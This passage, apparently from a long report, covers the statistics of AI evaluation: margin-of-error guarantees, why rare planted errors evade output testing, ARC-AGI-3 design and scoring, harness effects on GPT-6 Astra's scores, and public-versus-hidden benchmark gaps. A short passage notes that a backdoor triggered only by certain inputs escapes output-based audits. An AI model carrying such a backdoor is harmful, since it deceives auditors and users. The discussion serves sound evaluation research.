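In the office example V is 0.36, so sharing the sample adds little to the bound. If the environments have no tasks in common, 1 + V equals m and sharing does not reduce the sample size needed. When they overlap heavily, the bound grows slowly as more are added, because m appears only inside the logarithm. With δ = 0.05 and the same V, going from 20 environments to 1,000 increases the bound by about 65%. Wu and colleagues prove that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable in general. They also show that sample sizes must grow with V, but only for testing methods that satisfy a further condition on the overlap, and they leave open whether that condition is necessary.

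A tester can cover infinitely many environments with a finite set of representatives if every environment is close to one of them, meaning that the two differ by at most ε/2 in the probability they give to any set of tasks. A model's average score then differs by at most ε/2 between an environment and its representative, so estimates for the representatives also apply to the other environments, with at most ε/2 of added error.

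These results show that a certificate can cover many users without a separate test for each. But to calculate the weights, the tester must know how common each kind of task is in each environment, and testers often lack this information. If a customer sends a kind of task that the shared sample never includes, the divergence is infinite and no weighting can correct for it.

### One error in a million

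A buyer may want a stronger promise, that a model gets every task in a family right. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sums of two numbers that are each 20 binary digits long. If a model gets one in a million of them wrong, a tester who tries 10,000 random sums has only about a 1% chance of finding an error. The tester would need to try about three million to have a 95% chance.

Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the questions more cleverly does not help in general. They consider a model that is either perfect or wrong on one unbroken block of inputs at a random position. Until a question falls inside the block, the two possibilities produce identical results, and earlier answers give no hint of where to look next. If the block contains a millionth of all inputs, 250,000 questions have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting it. The proof works even for very simple models,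 since a program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies inside a block. The tester can therefore ask more questions than it would take to describe the model completely and still not know whether it is perfect.

The guarantee for averages still holds. After a model answers 10,000 random sums correctly, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such sums is at most about 0.03%, and the faulty model in the example is well below that. This is good enough for many purposes, but not for a system that handles ten million sums a day, where the faulty model would make about ten errors daily, or for one with opponents who look for the errors and can then repeat them at will.

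The theorem also allows for exceptions, because it covers what a tester can prove about an entire class of possible models. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in certain positions of an input is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the tester knows that a model computes some parity function, 20 random inputs will expose a wrong one with a probability of more than 99.9999%. The test works because the tester already knows what form any errors must take.

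Language models don't come with such a guarantee. Their arithmetic errors may often follow a pattern, such as being more common with longer numbers, and a tester who knows the pattern can concentrate on the difficult cases. But a backdoor, a fault deliberately planted to appear only with a certain trigger, is much like the hidden block in the proof. To rule it out, an auditor needs evidence from something other than outputs, such as the model's weights or training records.

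### Where the tasks come from

The guarantee for averages depends on random sampling, and most benchmarks don't use it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, finds that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling (drawing at random within each category). Another 27.0% used convenience samples (tasks that happened to be available). The review gives the example of reusing questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions may overstate its ability with ordinary numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

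ARC-AGI-3 is a carefully made, difficult test, but its games, including the 55 in the semi-private set, are not a random sample of all possible games. The ARC Prize Foundation had a studio design them and tested 414 candidates on members of the public. It considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. It also rejected games that resembled each other too closely, and it deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

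If we treat the 55 games as a random sample from a hypothetical population of all the games the same studio would have produced under the same rules, the 13-point margin describes how much the score might change with another batch from that studio. Miller openly makes this kind of assumption, treating the questions in a test as if they came at random from an infinite, unseen population. The assumption is reasonable for the games, and someone could test it by having the studio make another 55 and comparing the scores. But the margin would still have no bearing on games from a different studio, let alone on office work.

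Selection can distort a score far more than chance does. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that real conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag, so they usually don't form a probability sample, in which every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose a model handles 80% of conversations well, but the bad ones are twice as likely to reach a grader. The graders will then find a success rate of about 67%. Collecting more conversations in the same way would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. A tester who knew the selection rates could reweight the results and recover the 80%.

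The difference between a test and real use can be larger still. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a study in which language models scored 95% in evaluation but 34% in deployment. It attributes the gap partly to differences between the test and real tasks and partly to different definitions of success. A margin of error calculated from the test results would not have predicted this 61-point drop.

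A tester can still obtain the full guarantee by creating the population first. This means writing a large pool of tasks, or more easily using a generator to produce one, describing how the pool was made, and drawing the test from it at random. The score then holds for the whole pool, within its margin of error. Applying the result to real work requires a separate argument that the pool resembles that work.

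Part of that argument can be numerical. Suppose a model scores 90% on a pool of tasks, and a company's records show that 90% of its own tasks resemble those in the pool, in kind and in proportion. Leaving the margin of error aside, the model will succeed on at least 81% of the company's tasks if it fails all the unfamiliar ones, and on at most 91% if it passes them all. If only half of the company's tasks resemble those in the pool, the minimum falls to 45%.

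## The ARC-AGI tests: design, scoring and results

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019, when Chollet published a set of grid puzzles with his paper on measuring intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. The series has had three versions, and the third has produced the most disputed scores.

### The grid puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of objects moving as if pulled by gravity.

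A very small puzzle of this kind might use three-by-three grids. In the first pair, a red cell moves from the top of its column to the bottom. The rule could be "move down two rows" or "fall to the bottom". In the second pair, a blue cell starts in the middle row and also ends at the bottom, which rules out "move down two rows". The new grid has a green cell at the top of a column and a yellow cell at the bottom of the same column. The solver should leave the yellow cell in place and draw the green one just above it, although neither example showed one cell landing on another.

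For several years, computers did badly at these puzzles. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private set by searching through huge numbers of short programs. In 2024, Chollet put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Both scores were on a semi-private set of 100 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

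ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules with several steps, which take people about five minutes to work out instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. The grand prize required a score of 85%.

Cognizant's result shows that a score on ARC-AGI-1 now provides little information about the system that achieved it. The company trained a model with only 75 million parameters from scratch, using nothing but ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. That is roughly o3's score, though on different puzzles. The model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

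### Games without instructions

The foundation came to believe that leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, so for ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, it changed the format as well as the tasks. The test has 135 small turn-based games, called environments, played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and human testers received the same information.

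One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer sees only coloured shapes and has to find out which one is the player, what the others do and what ends the level. They have to gather evidence by deciding what to try, unlike in a grid puzzle, where all the evidence is available from the start.

Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The first level is deliberately easy. In the game ls20, a player who presses keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. The foundation's general limit on the chance of winning a level by random play was 1 in 10,000. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge of the world is of little help.

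The foundation published 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, put 55 in the semi-private set and kept 55 fully private. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers plenty of practice material. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games only demonstrate the format. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games, so practising on the public games prepares a system for only part of what the hidden ones require.

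To check that two games were different enough, the ARC Prize Foundation compared the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game has a 400-line solution, the pair fails when a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both. This test catches only near-duplicates, because a 500-line program that solved both games would reuse most of its code, yet the pair would still pass. The hidden games may therefore have more in common than the test can detect, which would put the effective sample size below 55.

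When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of about ten testers solved each one. Most people can't solve most of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the public games, all ten players finished r11l but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end, and the hidden games are harder.

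### From moves to a percentage

A system earns nothing for a level that it doesn't complete. For a completed level, its score depends on how many moves it made compared with people playing the game for the first time. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the system made, the level score in the original rules is

S = min(1, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a system at about five times the number of moves a person would make, because the runs are expensive. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at any length between moves without losing points.

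The score for a game with n levels is an average in which each level's weight is its number:

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The final score is the mean over all games.

Five levels are enough to show how this works, although real games have more. The weights then add up to 15. Suppose a system completes the first level in as many moves as the baseline, completes the second and third in twice as many, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its efficiency on the three completed levels is 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and the game score is

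(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 2.25 / 15 = 15%.

The system has completed three of five levels and scores 15%. If it had matched baseline efficiency on all three, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%.

A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 reflects both how much of the games a system completes and how efficiently it plays, so it is not a share of tasks solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warns against comparing it with scores on the earlier versions. A score of 62.7% could come from a system that completes about 63% of the games at baseline efficiency and no levels in the rest, or from one that finishes every level of every game with about 26% more moves than the baseline.

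ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the foundation changed two of the rules on 14 April 2026. The baseline had been the second-lowest number of moves that any tester needed for the level. It is now the median number among testers who completed the level (with an even number of testers, the higher of the middle two). One reason for the change was that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest possible number of moves unreachable, however well the person played afterwards.

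The second change raised the limit on a level's score from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for a weak one. The paper's equation limits the ratio h/a before squaring it. That order makes no difference with a limit of 1, but with a limit of 1.15 it would let a level score 1.15², or about 1.32. ARC Prize's current documentation gives the maximum as 1.15, which a system reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. The extra credit can't replace missing levels, so a system that completes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game.

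ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the changes at about half a percentage point, for people and AI alike. In the March version of the paper, the best model at release was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. In the April version, it is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%, up from 0.25%. The score on a single level can change much more. If the second-best person took 10 moves and the median person took 14, the score of a system that took 20 moves rose from 25% to 49%. The models in the March version completed too few levels for this to change their totals much.

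The pseudonymous forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, accuses the foundation of choosing its metric so that people score high and AI scores low. The complaint has some basis for people's scores, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so scoring 100% takes much better play than the average person's. But the metric doesn't explain the models' low scores at release. A level is cut off at about five times the human number of moves, so completing one earns roughly 4% or more, and a model that averages 0.5% has failed most of the levels.

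### What two settings changed

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 30.2%. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's result because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI staff read some of the attempts and concluded that the harness was much of the problem.

Like other reasoning models, Sol writes out private reasoning before each reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and the model's short visible notes, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 moves, so a model's first moves could be dropped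 from the history before it finished the level.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better. OpenAI's experiment does show that the settings matter, because it tested the same model on the same games with different settings.

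The Decoder also reports Chollet's reply, which was conciliatory. He objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to any customer of the model and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admits that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but he accepts this if the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

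### A harness built for the games

Chollet's objection to specially built harnesses has some experimental support. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0.0% in bp35.

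The foundation infers that the model could read the screens well enough all along, since it played tr87 almost perfectly with the right help. This inference is sound. The foundation also concludes that the 97.1% score depends on human strategy that happened to suit tr87 and not bp35. That conclusion is less secure, because bp35 is also much harder for people, with 2 of 14 testers finishing it compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. Even a perfectly general harness might have failed on bp35 with a model as weak as Opus 4.6, and two games are too few to tell whether the strategy or the game's difficulty explains the result.

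A harness can even complete the games without help from the model. The foundation has released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. For that reason, it never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published two sets of results for it on the semi-private games. With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

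| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores differ by 37 points, far more than the margin of error for 55 games. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. Even with no reasoning, Astra scores 34 points more than it does with maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out most of the games, but in the Standard harness it kept losing what it had learned. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

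News reports disagree about whether the adapter gives OpenAI an unfair advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. According to TNW, it uses documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize has published the testing code. Rivals can't run their own models on OpenAI's servers, but they can offer similar features. The adapter also meets Chollet's condition that the settings be available to any customer.

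The next table shows what each of the scores belongs to.

| Score | Model | Software around it | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official minimal harness | 55 semi-private |
| 97.1% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke harness, built around three public games | A version of one public game |
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official minimal harness | 55 semi-private |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept and history compacted | 25 public |
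| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Official minimal harness | 55 semi-private |
| 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard harness | 55 semi-private |
| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter harness | 55 semi-private |

The comparable scores across models are 0.50%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7%, because they come from the same games and nearly the same interface. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. Astra probably also improved on Sol by a wide margin under the more generous conditions, because Sol's 38.3% came from easier games.

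The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra through software that keeps its reasoning, because the system tested is closer to the one they would have. If their software discards the reasoning after every step, their system would be more like the one that scored 62.7%. A certificate that named only "GPT-6 Astra" would not make clear which of the two systems it covered.

### Two readings of the Astra result

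At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may one day look back on it as the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. ARC Prize, which makes the test, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more moves than people even in the games they could win. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that by this measure Astra had surpassed human parity. The measure does not include cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

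ARC Prize says it is cautious because the test is narrow. The rules of each game are fixed, the same move always has the same effect and every level has a definite end, which is seldom the case in real work. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This is consistent with what it said in the spring, when it released its data on human players and offered the gap between people and AI as proof that AGI had not arrived. A system that can't learn simple games that some untrained people can learn lacks something that people have, but it could gain that ability and may still lack other things. The position may look like a change of standard, partly because Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an alarm. Chollet told reporters after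 the release that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is also what ARC Prize said about Astra.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI changed several published figures after the launch, and a draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 instead of 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's table at different effort levels, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better of two genuine runs. Picking the best of six runs raises the reported score a little, but all six adapter runs scored above 96%, and the choice of harness made far more difference.

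Live Science also cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose general index of model performance gave Astra 61 at its launch, the same as Sol. The index combines many kinds of task, so gains in some can cancel losses in others, but the equal scores indicate that Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 was not matched by similar jumps on every kind of task. The ARC-AGI-3 score also does not show whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, which affects how far the result applies to other unfamiliar tasks.

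### The fully private games

The 55 fully private games are for the ARC Prize 2026 competition, where entrants submit systems that run on the data-science site Kaggle under strict computing limits. Entries must be open source, which excludes the leading commercial models.

ARC Prize has named the winners of the first milestone prize, for the best entries up to 30 June, but gave no scores in the announcement. Tufa Labs won first place with a system built on an open model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model played worse with tools they had designed by hand than when it improvised. The developer who came third found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

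A second milestone period ended on 30 September. Entries for the main prizes close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026. In early October, ARC-AGI-3 was still the latest version of the test. ARC Prize is considering what to test next, including whether AI systems can improve themselves and whether they can invent things without being given a goal.

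## How scores change when the test is hidden

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones, but the semi-private games are also harder, so memorisation may not explain any of the difference. Researchers began comparing known tests with unseen counterparts long before ARC-AGI-3, and they have nearly always struggled to separate the effect of secrecy from other differences between the two sets.

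### New photographs for old tests

By 2019, researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. Many researchers tuned their models by repeatedly checking scores on the same test images, so the models might have become good at classifying those particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images. They drew new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling procedures, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

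Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scores 60% would score about 46%, so the better model loses slightly less. If overuse of the old test had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning.

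Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is what a model gains from tuning to the old test images. The distribution gap comes from differences between the old and new images, such as how hard they are. The rest is chance, which accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 images. They concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, partly because they could change average accuracy by 14 points by choosing different photographs from the same correctly labelled pool. When they chose the photographs that people recognised most readily, the models did 2.1 points better than on the original test.

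The team had tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones. They showed each image to about ten paid workers, recorded how many agreed with its label, and matched the two sets on this figure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this method. Suppose 90% of workers agree with the label of an easy image and 50% with the label of a hard one, and 90% of the old images are easy but only half of the new candidates are. If seven out of ten workers agree with an image's label, the image has an 82% chance of being easy if it is old and a 33% chance if it is new. Matching the two sets on agreement therefore makes the new one harder.

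Engstrom and colleagues measured the images again with 40 workers each. On average, 85.2% of workers recognised the old images and 80.7% recognised the new ones, although the new images had looked slightly easier in the first measurement. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop. Anyone who uses rough measures of difficulty to match a hidden test to a public one can make the same mistake.

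### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions mostly avoid this problem. The site divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random, so the parts differ in difficulty only by chance. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

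The public and hidden scores agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Among the best entries, the public score was sometimes higher than the hidden one, but typically by less than one percentage point. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger differences. In one, the test data had not been split at random, and the other four had very small test sets. One of these four had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people, so its effective sample size was tiny. The study leaves out changes in rank because entries with almost equal scores often swap places by chance.

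These results show that people can reuse a large test many times without much harm. They don't show that contamination is harmless, because Kaggle's entrants never had the answers to either part of the test, whereas a language model may have trained on a public benchmark's answers.

### School arithmetic

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems from 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write a similar set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers worked from GSM8K examples and aimed for the same number of solution steps. Other people then solved every problem, and the team discarded any for which the answers differed.

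The team also tested whether the two sets matched. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In a timed trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. A trial this small could miss a modest difference in difficulty.

Scores were up to 8 points lower on the hidden test, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Because the drops were unequal, two models with the same GSM8K score could be several points apart on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's test items tended to lose more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The relationship was only moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36.

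Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may also have seen GSM8K but become good enough not to need memorised answers. Alternatively, the developers of those models may have cleaned the training data better. The first explanation seems more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

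Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 new tests of 100 questions. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggest contamination as one explanation. But the 21 results are not independent evidence, because all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would have done better on them.

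GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the new versions. Llama's result is more useful because harder numbers should have lowered a small model's score. As with GSM1k, the unequal drops could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also take the variation in scores across the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst scores of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone can produce a spread this large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on tests of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart.

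The largest drops, of up to about 65%, came from adding irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Because the added detail tests whether a model can ignore distractions, a lower score is not evidence that the model had memorised the original problem.

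### Before and after the training cut-off

Programming contests regularly produce new problems, so testers don't have to write imitations of old ones. LiveCodeBench dates its problems, which lets testers compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended. The 2024 LiveCodeBench paper reported that one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023, around the time the model's training data ended.

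A sudden drop in a model's score at its training cut-off is better evidence of memorisation than a low score on new problems. Contest problems may get harder over the years, but they are unlikely to get suddenly harder in the same month that a developer stops collecting data. If the score of a second model with a later cut-off stays level in that month, the problems probably did not get harder. Cut-offs also matter for rankings, because a model with a later cut-off has an unfair advantage on problems that it has seen and its rival has not. A fair ranking uses only problems published after the cut-offs of all the models being compared.

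### Public and commercial code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 software tasks. A model receives a whole codebase and a description of a change, and has to write code that passes the tests. The team published 731 of the tasks, from 11 open-source codebases whose licences discourage companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from private code that the team bought from 18 startups. The team keeps these commercial tasks secret but reports scores on them.

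Two models appear in both sets of results. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Both models scored much lower on the commercial tasks. Their order also reversed, though that may be due to chance. GPT-5 solved about 43 commercial tasks and Sonnet 4 about 25, which would be a statistically significant difference if the tasks were independent. But each startup's codebase supplied about 15 tasks on average, and related tasks provide less evidence than independent ones.

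The steep falls are not good evidence of memorisation either. Deng and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of commercial codebases, which could explain them on its own. They also expect the public code's licences to have kept it out of companies' training data. If they are right, the models had no memorised answers to the public tasks, so memorisation can't explain the gap.

A third set should allow a better comparison. It has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source codebases of the same type as the public ones, and Deng and colleagues are keeping it private to check for overfitting later. Even this comparison will be rough for a single model. If the model's success rate varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance differences between the 11 public codebases and the 12 hidden ones could produce a gap of up to about 12 points.

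### A wider gap on a more private index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. In version 4.2, released on 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private, held-out test sets to 40%, saying it aimed to prevent developers from gaming the index. Version 5 followed on 27 October and gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

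The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. This counts Kimi as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models with released weights were 26 points behind. One possible explanation is that open-weight models had memorised the public tests or trained for them, and that this did not help them on the private tests.

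Scores on the individual tests give this idea little support. Five private tests make up the 60%, according to the weights that Artificial Analysis lists. The open-weight gap is widest on two of the four other tests. Kimi was 31 points behind Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, an exam with 1,000 difficult questions, and 25 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 scientific research tasks. These two tests have weights of 10% and 15%, so together they account for almost 7 of the 12 points.

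Kimi, an open-weight model, has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding test, but the best open-weight model is 18 points behind the top model on FrontierCode 2.0, a private one. Practice on public tests could produce this pattern, but the two tests also reward different things. A Terminal-Bench task requires only that the result pass automated tests, whereas FrontierCode's graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the code.

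Version 5 also covers different subjects and is harder. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two and dropped many easy questions from others. It cut CritPt, a test of research-level physics, from 70 questions to 40 by removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models would have solved the other 30, the gap on all 70 would be about 9 points. Removing easy questions can therefore widen a gap even if no model has memorised anything.

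Gaps between the same model's scores at low and maximum effort also widened. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 to 20. Each pair of scores comes from one trained model, so differences in training data can't be the cause. These increases are as large as the 9-point increase in the open-weight gap, which suggests that the new index spreads scores out in general. Developers may still have trained some open-weight models for the public tests, but the wider gap doesn't establish that they did.

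### A comparison that would isolate memorisation

To measure how much publishing test items raises a model's score, a tester needs two sets of items that differ only in whether developers could have seen them. One group of writers should produce all the items under the same instructions. People then attempt every item, and the tester pairs items that people solve equally often. The tester publishes one item from each pair, chosen by coin toss.

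The coin toss matters more than the pairing because it prevents any systematic difference between the two sets, including differences nobody thought to measure. It also avoids the ImageNet bias, since both items in a pair come from the same pool and errors in measuring their difficulty favour neither set.

The tester publishes one of two test sets with its answers, keeps the other secret and waits for developers to train new models. Each model then takes both sets in the same harness, with the same number of attempts. The tester should include a model trained before publication as a control. The scores in this table are invented.

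| Model | Public items | Private items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 71% | 70% | 1 point |
| Trained after publication | 84% | 75% | 9 points |

The older model can't have memorised any of the items, so its 1-point gap comes from chance or a small difference in difficulty. Subtracting this from the newer model's gap gives an estimate that the newer model gained 8 points from publication. The newer model still leads by 5 points on the private items, compared with 13 on the public ones. The two models should be of similar ability, because harder items can lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, as they did on ImageNet.

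The experiment also needs many items. If a model solves about 80% of them, each set needs roughly 1,000 independent items to detect a 5-point gap four times out of five. Writing that many arithmetic problems is feasible, but writing that many games would be very expensive.

In October, Artificial Analysis published a new subset of the questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Because it adjusted the subset to make accuracy consistent between the public and private questions, the absence of a gap now is uninformative. But if later models do better on the public questions than on the private ones, publication will be a likely reason.

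### What a gap can show

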